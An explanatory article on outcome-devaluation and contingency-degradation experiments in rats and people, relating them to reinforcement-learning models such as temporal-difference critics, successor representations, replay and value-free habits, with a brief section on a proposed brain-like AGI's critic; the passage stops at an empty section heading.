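# Outcome devaluation experiments and out-of-date values in learned critics

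## What a devaluation test is and why it bears on learned critics

Outcome devaluation is a procedure from the psychology of learning. An experimenter trains an animal or a person to perform an action for a reward, makes the reward undesirable without involving the action, and then observes whether the action stops. If it stops, the learner's behaviour depends on the reward's current value. If it continues, something left over from training is causing it. Psychologists use the procedure to find out whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food that it currently wants. The procedure is also useful for thinking about artificial agents, because many programs that learn from reward store predictions of reward, and those predictions can stay the same after the facts that produced them have changed.

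Adams and Dickinson (1981) first reported the effect in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. The rats received the free food on separate days from the lever food in one experiment and in strict alternation with it in the other. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the lever food and the control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that they did this by letting a rat eat the sucrose pellets it had worked for and making it ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Over several such pairings, the rats came to eat less. All the rats then went back to the lever for an extinction test,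 in which pressing produces nothing. The experimental group pressed less than the controls.

Pressing the lever had never brought any rat a pellet it disliked, either before or during that test. The rats had learned on separate occasions that pressing yields this food and that this food is now bad, and they had to combine these two facts to press less.

### What each step is for

The devaluation has to happen away from the lever because illness that followed a press could punish pressing, and a rat might then press less without knowing what the lever produces. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* stresses that the reward changes value while the animal is not performing the action. The control rats also became ill and lost their taste for a food, so a general loss of appetite or a general wariness after the injections would have slowed both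 groups alike.

An experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows why the food is withheld during the test. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, a lever press and a chain pull, with half the rats starting on the lever and half on the chain. After one session in which the sequence earned a sugar solution, eight rats had the lithium injection at once and eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In the next day's extinction test, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. Two days later the sequence earned sugar again, and the rats injected immediately soon cut back on both actions. Had the experimenters run only that last session, they would have concluded that both actions depended on the sugar's value, even though the rats cut back on the first action only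 after they had received the sugar again.

Experimenters also need a manipulation check, a separate measurement showing that the outcome lost its value. Adams and Dickinson ran later sessions in which the foods were again available as rewards, and confirmed that the two groups had aversions of similar strength. A more common check is to offer the food and weigh what the animal eats. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had access to one of two foods for an hour and then took a ten-minute unrewarded test. The researchers then gave them free access to both foods for ten minutes to see whether they avoided the one they had filled up on.

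That experiment devalued the food by satiety, which is gentler than poisoning and wears off, so the same animal can be tested in both conditions. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used satiety with 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had worked for on one test day and to the other flavour on another day, which made it equally full but left the earned flavour attractive. A ten-minute test without rewards followed each period of free access. Mice that had spent two days on the main training schedule pressed much less after filling up on the earned flavour, while mice that had spent seven days on it pressed about equally on both test days.

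### Goal-directed actions and habits

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes when the outcome's value changes or when the link between the action and the outcome changes. Under the two criteria in *Actions and Habits* (2018), the learner must desire the outcome and believe that the action causes it. A habit is an action that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that a rat pressing a lever out of habit keeps working for a pellet that it would refuse if offered it.

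Researchers infer a habit from the absence of a devaluation effect, but habit is only one possible explanation for that absence. The aversion may be too weak, or the animal may not be able to tell the two foods apart (Manusky and colleagues ran a separate group of eight mice to rule that out). The rats in the sugar experiment kept performing the first action because they had not yet found out, by tasting the sugar again, that it had become unpleasant. This process is called incentive learning. In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues let some animals taste the sugar again between the illness and the test, and those animals did perform the first action less.

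### Critics, actors and cached values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, gives a precise account of how an agent could come to behave like a habitual rat. Reward here is a number the agent receives when something good or bad happens. One part of the agent, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, a thought or an action, and another part, the actor, selects actions. When events turn out better or worse than the critic predicted, the difference, called the prediction error, adjusts both parts.

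The usual rule for training a critic is temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form it has two lines:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The agent's current situation is s, the next one is s′, and r is the reward it receives in moving between them. V(s) is the critic's stored prediction of the total reward from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less than immediate reward. Adding r to the discounted prediction for s′ gives a new estimate of the total reward from s, and the prediction error δ is this estimate minus V(s). Each update moves V(s) part of the way towards the new estimate, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far.

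The simulated agent in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* has a task simple enough to trace this by hand. It earns a reward of one by pressing a lever and then entering a food magazine (the recess where pellets arrive). A temporal-difference critic learning this task would raise its stored values one step at a time, working backwards from the pellet. It doesn't predict the first pellets, so a positive δ raises the value of being at the magazine after a press. On later rounds, pressing the lever takes the agent into a situation whose value has already risen. That produces a positive δ at the press, before any food arrives, which raises the value of being at the lever too.

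The critic stores a cached value for being at the lever, a single number that summarises expected future reward without recording which outcome it came from. Suppose the agent then eats the food somewhere else and finds it poisonous, so that eating it brings a reward of minus one. The update changes V only for situations the agent passes through, so when the agent returns to the lever, the critic gives the same high number as before. This is now a stale value, a cached value that no longer matches what the outcome is worth to the agent. It will fall during an extinction test, because presses go unrewarded and each one yields a negative δ. But it would fall just as fast in an agent whose food had not been poisoned, so experimenters compare groups or test days instead of just checking whether pressing declines.

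The actor can fall out of date as well. In a simple design it holds a strength H(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and the critic's error trains it:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + βδ

where β is the actor's own learning rate. A strength of this kind closely resembles what Bouton describes as the traditional idea of a habit, in which reward stamps in a bond between a stimulus and a response. Once the bond exists, the response needs no prediction of value at all. This matters for any argument that runs from lever pressing to critics. A devaluation test measures behaviour, and a rat that goes on pressing might have a stale critic, or a stale actor, or both. Finding out which requires either a look inside the animal or a model detailed enough for the possibilities to predict different behaviour.

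The alternative to looking up a stored number is model-based evaluation, in which the agent works out an action's value afresh from its predicted consequences and what they are worth now. In the simplest case, with a single step from action to outcome,

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it performs a, and u(o) is the outcome's present worth. When the pellets become poisonous, u(pellet) falls and the value of pressing falls with it the next time the agent does the sum, without a single further press. The catch is that the sum takes time and needs a decent model of the world. A cached value is ready immediately, hence the speed and accuracy in the simulation's title.

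"Model-based" and "goal-directed" come from different fields, and the first describes a computation while the second describes a pattern of behaviour. There is some evidence that the two go together. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, volunteers took a devaluation test and a multi-step choice task that tests whether people use knowledge of the task's structure. As a group, they showed both devaluation sensitivity and the model-based pattern of choice. The result is modest, since one analysis included 14 people and the other 17, and two group averages cannot show that one mechanism produced both.

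### Breaking the link instead of changing the worth

An action can also stop being worthwhile while its outcome stays as attractive as ever, because the outcome starts to arrive anyway. Contingency degradation creates this situation: the experimenter gives the outcome whether or not the learner acts. The standard measure is

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

the probability of the outcome given the action, minus its probability without the action. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people on a key press that earned coins with probability 0.6, while doing nothing earned none, so ΔP was 0.6. They then raised the probability of coins for doing nothing to 0.9. Pressing still paid off six times in ten, exactly as before, yet each press now made coins less likely, and ΔP was −0.3. In *Impairments in action–outcome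 learning in schizophrenia*, the degraded action led to a snack with probability 0.2 and so did waiting, which puts ΔP at zero.

To control both probabilities, the experimenter has to stop the learner's rate of responding from changing them. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, did this with 57 rats working for water. Hammond divided the session into one-second intervals and set one probability of reward for intervals with a press and another for intervals without one.

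For a single outcome O with worth u, ignoring the effort of acting, acting is worth P(O | A) · u and not acting is worth P(O | not A) · u. The advantage of acting is therefore ΔP · u, where ΔP is the difference between the two probabilities. Devaluation lowers only u, and degradation lowers only ΔP. These changes correspond to the desire and belief criteria for goal-directed action, respectively, and a purely model-based agent would respond to either.

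A devaluation test in extinction gives clearer evidence about stale cached values than a degradation test does. During degradation, outcomes are still delivered, so the learner experiences the new arrangement while being tested. A critic with only cached values can gradually learn that waiting brings as much reward as pressing. A learner that adjusts may therefore have worked out the consequences, or it may just have updated its stored values quickly. Devaluation in extinction rules out the second explanation because the outcome is withheld during the test.

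### A critic in a proposed brain-like machine

Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, has proposed an account of human motivation in which a learned critic is central. His broader interest is brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn by the same principles as the brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he describes the brain as running a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning.

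On this account, a learned world model, mostly in the cortex, produces thoughts, which can be plans, memories or ideas of what is about to happen. Many learned assessors then score each thought, each by predicting one signal, such as an imminent sweet taste. One of them predicts valence, Byrnes's term for how good or bad the thought is overall. Innate circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem combines these scores with its own information about pain, hunger and the like to determine the valence. A thought with positive valence persists and can drive movement, while one with negative valence is replaced by another thought. The innate circuitry also supplies the signals that train the assessors. In reinforcement learning terms, the valence assessor is the critic, and the part that produces thoughts combines the actor with the model.

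The training differs from the textbook rule in that, much of the time, the innate circuitry accepts the assessor's guess as correct. In Byrnes's example, someone feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. Nothing good happens for half a minute, but the learned score on the thought "I'm getting my sweater" keeps the person climbing. While the thought stays the same and the circuitry accepts the guess, the guess serves as its own training target, so the error is zero and the stored score does not change. The score changes when the circuitry overrides the guess, as when the sweater turns out to be warm, or (in Byrnes's reading of a well-known experiment) when a salt-starved rat is about to taste salt that it has learned to dislike.

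Such a system is model-based because it plans with a model of the world. But it scores each thought with a predictor trained on past outcomes, so it uses cached values as well as planning. Even though the system as a whole is model-based, a particular score may not reflect the agent's current needs.

This account is Byrnes's own hypothesis about brains and brain-like AGI, not a consensus among neuroscientists. He expects many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, to reject his premise that the cortex learns from scratch during a lifetime. Because nobody has built a brain-like AGI that could be given a devaluation test, any evidence has to come from animals, people and simpler artificial agents.

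Stale values matter because someone may want to work out what such a machine is after by reading its critic. Byrnes warns that the machine would go on learning as it ran, so an observer might have to keep stopping it to study its changing desires. Stale values would add a different difficulty, because even an up-to-date reading of the critic may give a value that lags behind what the agent would now choose on reflection. A high value attached to some concept could mean that the agent wants that thing now, or only that it led to reward in the past.

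## Formal models of when a stored value falls out of date

The lever task is small enough to work through with numbers. Suppose that pressing the lever leads to a food state, in which a pellet lies in the tray, and that eating the pellet brings a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the agent has practised until its prediction errors have shrunk to nothing. The critic then holds V(food) = 1. The press earns nothing directly, so its cached value comes entirely from the food state:

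Q(press) = 0 + γV(food) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Now the pellets become worthless, and the agent learns this away from the lever. A model-based agent recomputes the value of pressing by following the steps from the press to the food state to the reward, which is now 0. It gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 before it presses the lever again. An agent with only cached values still has a value of 0.9 for pressing.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, explain that an agent that searches a model needs only local experience with whatever has changed, while an agent that relies on cached values has to relearn each one, usually by travelling the whole path from the decision to the outcome several times.

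### Why values further from the outcome lag longer

Relearning starts when the lever delivers pellets again. On each trial the agent presses, updates the value of pressing, eats, and then updates the value of the food state. Eating now brings 0, so the food state loses a tenth of its remaining value each time. The value of pressing moves a tenth of the way towards 0.9 × V(food), using whatever number the food state holds at that moment. After n trials,

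V(food) = 0.9ⁿ

Q(press) = 0.9ⁿ(0.9 + 0.1n)

After ten trials the food state is worth about 0.35 and pressing about 0.66, although the correct value of both has been 0 throughout.

The first trial does not change the value of pressing. The agent compares its stored 0.9 with 0.9 × 1, since the food state has not yet lost any value, and finds no error. The critic trains each value on the stored value of the next situation instead of on the eventual reward, a shortcut known as bootstrapping, so the value of pressing stays too high while the food state's value is too high. If the agent must also walk to the lever, and the walk starts with a value of 0.81, that value does not change for the first two trials.

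| Trials with worthless pellets | Food state | Pressing | Walking to the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Pressing takes twenty trials to fall to the level that the food state reached in ten, and by then the walk still has two thirds of its original value. The learning rate matters just as much. For any α below 1 and any γ, the value of pressing after n trials is

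Q(press) = γ(1 − α)ⁿ[1 + nα/(1 − α)]

With α at 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten trials would lower it only from 0.900 to 0.896.

These figures assume that the critic learned nothing about the food state while the pellets were being devalued. If the agent ate bad pellets elsewhere and the critic treats those pellets and pellets in the tray as the same state, V(food) may already be 0 when the agent returns. The value of pressing would still start at 0.9, but it would then lose a tenth of its current value on each trial and reach 0.31 after ten. In an extinction test, if the agent gives the empty tray a value of 0, the value of pressing would fall at the same rate whether or not the pellets had been devalued.

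The lag depends on the number of trials, not on the hours elapsed, so an agent that rarely presses is slow to correct the value of pressing, and one that never presses again keeps the cached value of 0.9 indefinitely. The same arithmetic applies when a food becomes more attractive, except that the cached value is then too low.

### Letting the less uncertain controller decide

A brain or a machine could have both kinds of evaluation, and it would then need some way to choose between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the less uncertain one should win. Their simulated agent has a tree-search controller, which evaluates actions by following their consequences through a model, and a caching controller. Each holds a probability distribution over the true value of an action. The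 mean of the distribution is the controller's estimate, and the variance is its uncertainty:

Q(s, a) = mean of Q_tree, if Var(Q_tree) < Var(Q_cache)

Q(s, a) = mean of Q_cache, otherwise

The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where β sets how strongly it favours the better option. Suppose that β is 4 and that waiting is worth 0. If the cache wins with its stale 0.9, the agent presses on about 97 per cent of occasions. If tree search wins with 0, the agent presses on half of them. (The published simulations leave out discounting, so a trained press there is worth 1 instead of 0.9.)

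Uncertainty here means the agent's ignorance of a value, not randomness in the outcomes. An agent that knows a lever pays out half the time is certain of the lever's value.

Early in training, tree search has the advantage because it makes better use of scarce data. One new observation updates the model and immediately changes the estimate for every action that leads to that point. The cache passes the same information back one step at a time, as in the worked example. So uncertainty falls faster with tree search, even if both controllers start with the same amount.

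Practice narrows the gap in accuracy between the cache and the search, but would not by itself make the cache more accurate. Both controllers gradually discount old observations because the world may have changed, so some uncertainty always remains. This affects the cache more because it uses data less efficiently. The cache can become the more accurate controller because of a further assumption, that each step of search adds some inaccuracy. A search through many possible futures has to approximate, for instance by following only some of the branches, whereas looking up a cached value adds no such error. A lever press is further from the food than entering the magazine is, and the extra step of search eventually adds more inaccuracy than the cache's inefficient use of data. The cache then takes control of the press, which becomes insensitive to devaluation.

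The simulations reproduced this switch. Magazine entry also stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training, because evaluating it takes one fewer step. When two actions earned two different foods, the agent had less experience with each action, which hurt the cache more than the search, so even the lever press stayed sensitive. These results match the pattern that Daw and colleagues took from experiments with rats. The match is only moderate support for the model, because they knew the pattern when they built it and aimed for a unifying explanation rather than a close numerical fit.

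The account of long training also depends heavily on the assumption that search is inaccurate. In their 2005 chapter, Daw and colleagues mention other assumptions that could have the same effect. Search might take time or energy, or the caching controller might be based on the assumption of a more stable world. They also concede that the model does not explain why the schedule of rewards affects habit formation, which an older theory explains better. The model's predictions that go beyond the known pattern are more useful as tests. Frequent unexpected changes should favour tree search, because they leave less relevant data to learn from, and a demanding mental task should favour the cache.

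The model also gives a different explanation of incentive learning. Balleine and colleagues' rats had to taste the sugar again before they cut back on the earlier action, and the standard explanation is that animals learn a food's new worth by tasting it. In Daw and colleagues' account, the tree-search controller lowers its estimate straight after the illness, but it also becomes less certain because the animal has not yet experienced the food in its new condition. The cache's uncertainty is a stored number, so it stays low when it ought to rise. For an action far from the food, where tree search was only slightly more certain than the cache, this is enough for the cache to take control until the animal tastes the food again. If Daw and colleagues are right, an animal whose habit system had been disabled should adjust without tasting the food, whereas under the standard explanation it should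 still need the taste.

In this model, the critic's confidence goes out of date along with its values, so checking that confidence may not reveal which values are stale.

A change in behaviour does not mean that the cache has changed. When tree search controls the agent's behaviour, the cached value is still 0.9. Daw and colleagues accordingly expected brain activity in each system to follow that system's own preference, even when the other system was directing behaviour. An agent could therefore pass a devaluation test and still hold a stale value for the action it has just stopped performing.

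Many artificial planners combine the methods by searching a few steps ahead and then using a cached value for everything beyond. In the lever task, a planner that looked one step ahead would reach the food state and read off V(food). If V(food) has already dropped to 0, the planner gives pressing a value of 0 without trying the lever. If V(food) is still 1, the planner returns 0.9, which is as out of date as the cached value. Plans in Byrnes's proposed machine would likewise depend on which of the critic's values had been corrected.

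### Storing where actions lead

An agent can cache something other than value. The successor representation is a stored prediction of which situations will follow, kept apart from what each of them is worth. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as the expected number of future visits to each situation, with later visits discounted. If M(s, a, x) is that number for situation x after action a in situation s, and R(x) is the reward for arriving in x, then

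Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) R(x)

where the sum runs over all the situations x.

In the lever example, having eaten the pellet can be treated as a separate state. Pressing leads to the food state after one step and the eaten state after two, so M is 1 for the food state and 0.9 for the eaten state. The food state brings no reward and the eaten state brings 1, so pressing is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as before. When the agent learns away from the lever that eating pellets is now worth 0, it changes R(eaten), and the value of pressing becomes 0 the next time it computes the sum. The agent therefore passes the devaluation test without searching through a model.

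The successor representation does worse when the path changes. Suppose the pellets keep their value but a jammed flap now blocks access to them. The experimenter puts the agent directly at the tray, where it encounters the jammed flap. An agent with a full model updates one link, from the food state to the eaten state, and calculates that pressing is now worthless. The successor representation stores only the total, M(lever, press, eaten) = 0.9, rather than the separate links, so the value computed for pressing is still 0.9.

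To correct that total, the agent has to start from the lever again. The rule for updating M has the same form as the critic's, with visits in the place of rewards:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α[I(s′ = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows, and I(s′ = x) is 1 if that situation is x and 0 otherwise. If the agent discovered the jammed flap only by pressing, its predictions of reaching the eaten state would fall exactly as the cached values did, to 0.35 from the food state and 0.66 from the lever after ten trials. The successor representation removes the lag when an outcome's worth changes, but not when the transitions between situations change.

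The successor representation can also give wrong values after devaluation, because its stored visits depend on how the agent used to behave. Suppose the tray also holds a drink worth 0.5, which the agent has always ignored in favour of the pellet. Once the pellets are worthless, pressing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because the agent could take the drink. The successor representation gives 0, since it predicts no visits to the drink. Carvalho and colleagues note that such values are not exactly right until the agent's policy has adjusted, but call them "a good first guess".

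### Refreshing cached values between actions

Offline replay is another remedy. It keeps the cached values but updates them while the agent is not acting, by running the usual update rule on remembered or imagined steps. Whether this helps depends on what the agent replays. A memory from training includes the reward of 1 that the pellet used to bring, so replaying it unaltered pushes V(food) back towards 1 and makes the staleness worse.

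To update the value of pressing without actually pressing, the agent must combine the steps it remembers with the pellet's current value. It imagines pressing and reaching the food state, then updates with a reward of 0 because it knows the pellets are now worthless. Each imagined trial has the same effect as a real trial with worthless pellets. Ten imagined trials lower the value of pressing to 0.66, and 38 lower it to less than a tenth of its starting value.

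The order of the imagined steps affects how quickly the agent corrects its values, especially with a high learning rate. The lever task has no randomness to average out, so the agent could safely use a rate of 1 on imagined trials. If it starts at the food and works backwards, one pass sets V(food) to 0 and then Q(press) to 0. Working forwards from the lever takes two passes, because the first pass updates Q(press) using the old V(food). In a long chain of actions, working backwards saves many passes.

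Replay makes devaluation tests harder to interpret. An agent that only looks up cached values when it chooses might pass if it had time to replay between the devaluation and the test, but it would fail if tested immediately. Passing therefore does not prove that the agent worked out the consequences at the moment of choice. Experimenters who suspect replay could vary the interval. Replay also cannot correct a value if the agent's model does not yet contain the change or if the agent never simulates the relevant steps. It cannot correct an actor's response strengths if the agent trains only its critic on the simulated steps.

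### Habits that store no value

All the models so far assume that an agent which keeps pressing does so because of some prediction about reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, rejected that assumption. In their model a habit grows because the agent repeats an action, whatever the action brings. The usual form of the rule is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H[c(a) − H(s, a)]

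where H(s, a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in situation s, α_H is its learning rate, and c(a) is 1 for the action that the agent has just chosen and 0 for each of the others. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes the rule out in this way, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same equation with an adjustable upper limit. Neither reward nor prediction error appears anywhere in it, which is what separates this strength from the actor's strength in a standard actor-critic system.

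An agent that starts with no habit and presses fifty times in a row, with α_H at 0.1, reaches a habit strength of 0.995. Making the pellets worthless does not change the habit strength. If the agent presses ten more times and gets a worthless pellet each time, the strength rises to 0.998. It falls only when the agent does something else in front of the lever. If the agent instead waited ten times right after the original fifty presses, the strength would fall to about 0.35.

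*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* applies the rule outside the laboratory, to estimate how strongly individual physicians have formed a habit of dismissing a computer alert. It sets each physician's initial habit strength to 0, because the alert was new, and compares learning rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. After fifty dismissals in a row, habit strength would be 0.39 at the lowest rate and 0.995 at the highest.

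A controller that only repeats its past actions could never learn anything useful on its own. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues therefore pair it with a goal-directed controller that uses values. They classify both model-free and model-based learning as goal-directed. The habit controller learns from every action the agent takes, including those the goal-directed controller chose. If the goal-directed controller often picks the same action in the same situation, the habit controller learns to pick it too.

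Their simulation shows how this produces a lag. Action A is rewarded with a probability of 0.5 and action B is never rewarded. After 1,000 trials the probabilities swap. The goal-directed controller soon values B more highly, but the habit continues to favour A until the agent has been choosing B consistently for some time. Meanwhile the weight given to the goal-directed controller, which had shrunk as the habit grew, increases again.

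If habits work like this, continued pressing after devaluation is not evidence that the critic's values are out of date, because the agent would keep pressing even if the critic's V(food) were 0.

Some human results fit the idea. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent choice strengthened the habit, and this habit had little relation to value-based measures. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, where people had 600 milliseconds to respond, models with a habit strength that varies with repetition outperformed models without one.

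The main objection comes from experiments on action sequences. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats whose individual responses looked habitual under both devaluation and contingency degradation, but which performed the whole sequence leading to the affected outcome less often. If a value-free habit controlled the sequences, neither test should have reduced them. The paper proposes instead that a goal-directed process selects a sequence as a unit, and the animal then performs its parts without evaluating each one. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* suggests that no single mechanism explains all habit-like behavior. In its experiments with people, model-free learning best explained one habit-like pattern, and model-based selection of sequences best explained another.

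### When acting stops making a difference

Contingency degradation distinguishes these models in a way that devaluation cannot. In the example of the trained agent, pellets are still worth 1, but a pellet now arrives whether the agent presses or waits. This raises the value of waiting from 0 to 0.9, while the value of pressing stays at 0.9. The advantage of pressing over waiting, γ · ΔP · u, therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.

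The value of being at the lever, V(lever), behaves differently because it averages the values of the actions, weighted by how often the agent chooses each. For an agent that always pressed, V(lever) is 0.9 both before and after the change. For an agent that used to wait one time in five, it rises from 0.72 to 0.9. A critic that scores situations would therefore give the lever a high or even rising value when pressing stopped mattering. That value would not be stale, since being at the lever is at least as good as it was, but it would not indicate whether the agent has any reason to act.

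An actor can store that information instead. In advantage learning, the version of the actor-critic that Daw and colleagues use in their chapter, the actor caches how much better or worse each action is than the situation's own value:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the agent that waited one time in five, pressing had an advantage of 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18 and waiting had an advantage of 0 − 0.72 = −0.72. After degradation, the correct advantage for both is 0.

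In Molinero and colleagues' coin task, the value of the best available option rose by half, while the advantage of pressing the key fell below zero.

If the agent at the lever has only cached values, each wait that brings a pellet moves the value of waiting a tenth of the way towards 0.9. After ten such waits, the advantage of pressing has shrunk to 0.31. Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018), in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, see this as a serious problem for the view that habits are cached values. Model-free learning explains why habits are insensitive to devaluation, but it wrongly predicts that animals will respond to degradation if they get food for doing something other than pressing. It also wrongly predicts that responding will fall rapidly during omission training, in which the animal gets food for not pressing.

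Pauli and colleagues discuss two repairs. The first is that learning rates might shrink after long experience of a stable arrangement. With α at 0.01, the advantage of pressing would still be 0.81 after ten rewarded waits. The second is that repetition might strengthen the response directly, as in the value-free model, alongside whatever the animal learns from reward. They consider this strengthening a primary candidate for explaining insensitivity to degradation. The value-free and cached-value models could then be combined, with values mostly driving the response early on and repetition contributing more later.

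### What each model predicts

The table gives each model's prediction for a trained lever press. The "changed path" column refers to the jammed flap, which the agent discovers at the tray rather than by pressing.

| Model | Devaluation, tested in extinction | Worthless food delivered again | Changed path | Contingency degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based evaluation | Pressing falls at once | Pressing has already fallen | Pressing falls at once | Pressing falls as soon as the model includes the free food |
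| Cached action values | No devaluation effect | Pressing falls gradually, and later for actions further from the food | No change until the agent presses again | Pressing falls gradually, if the agent sometimes waits |
| Less uncertain controller wins | Effect after moderate training; none after long training on one action far from the food | Quick adjustment under tree search, gradual under the cache | Quick adjustment under tree search, none at first under the cache | Adjustment under either controller, slower under the cache |
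| Successor representation | Pressing falls at once | Pressing has already fallen | No change until the agent presses again | Gradual adjustment |
| Cached values with model-based replay | Effect if the agent has had time to replay | Faster fall than without replay | Effect if the agent has had time to replay | Faster adjustment than without replay |
| Value-free habit in control | No devaluation effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |

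Several models in the table make the same prediction, so one test can rule out some models but seldom leaves only one. An agent that stops pressing in extinction might be searching a model, using a successor representation or relying on values it updated an hour earlier. Daw and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that the tasks then in use were too simple to show whether sensitivity to devaluation came from a full model-based search.

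Fitting the models to more complicated behaviour does not fully solve the problem, because the fit depends on which alternatives the researcher has considered. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* summarises a reanalysis of a two-stage choice task, which found that a person who plans with a mistaken model of the task can easily look like someone who relies partly on cached values, and that many participants had mistaken models. The psychologist Anne Collins goes further, according to the summary of her talk in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025). She argues that people's learning from reward can come from working memory combined with habits that ignore outcomes, a mixture that resembles reinforcement learning without computing any values. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used flexible neural networks to find which components a model of human reward learning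 needs, and concluded that a single reward prediction, adjusted a little at a time, is not enough. Daw and Miller, who had proposed two of the competing models described here, were co-authors.

The models also cannot be used to establish their own parameter values. The ten-trial figures in the lever example depend on a learning rate picked for convenience, and the switch to habit in the uncertainty model depends on an assumed amount of noise in the search. Finding out which quantity a particular animal or machine stores requires measuring that quantity or interfering with it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe a dopamine signal that may correspond to the difference c(a) − H(s, a) in the habit rule. When Technology Networks reported on the work, the team was still testing whether disrupting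 that signal prevents habits from forming.

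## Devaluation and contingency experiments on rats' lever pressing

Several experimenters had failed to find a devaluation effect in rats before Adams and Dickinson succeeded in 1981. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, attribute the difference to how the rats earned their food. The failed studies used an interval schedule, in which a timer made the next pellet available and the first press after that collected it. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press had the same chance of producing a pellet, however long ago the last pellet had arrived.

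Devaluation reduced but did not eliminate these rats' pressing. In a 2016 passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson wrote that some of the remaining presses seemed unaffected by the food's loss of value. He and Adams suspected that these presses were habitual. If so, a rat's pressing can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual at the same time.

### Length of training

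Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, varied how much the rats practised. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, give the two amounts as around 250 and 500 pairings of a press with food. After the food had made them ill, rats with the shorter training pressed less in extinction, but those with the longer training pressed as much as rats whose food was still good.

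A rat that trains for twice as long also eats twice as many pellets, and animals learn aversions to familiar foods less readily than to new ones. If the rats with more training had acquired a weaker aversion, that alone would have made them press more. Manipulation checks are therefore especially important after long training.

Long training does not always produce insensitivity to devaluation. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats extensively on two actions, each earning a different food, then devalued one of the foods. The rats still cut back on the action that had earned it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many devaluation studies have found no habit after extensive training, and López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite Colwill and Triola (2002) as evidence against Adams's conclusion.

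Sensitivity to devaluation may not change in only one direction as training continues. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. Before the test, each rat had an hour to fill up on either the food it had earned or ordinary chow. Only the rats trained for eight days pressed less if they had filled up on the food they had earned. A strong habit seems unlikely after two days of training, and those rats may not have learned yet which food the lever produced.

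The way the two kinds of control combine also affects what a test can detect. Perez and Dickinson assume that they add together. Suppose a rat presses ten times a minute, six times because it wants the food and four times out of habit. Devaluation removes the six, a drop of 60 per cent. If further practice raises the habitual presses to 24 and leaves the others alone, devaluation lowers the total from 30 to 24. That is a drop of only 20 per cent, which a small experiment could easily miss, although the rat is as goal-directed as before. (Perez and Dickinson themselves expect the goal-directed part to shrink with practice.)

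### Rewards tied to presses or to elapsed time

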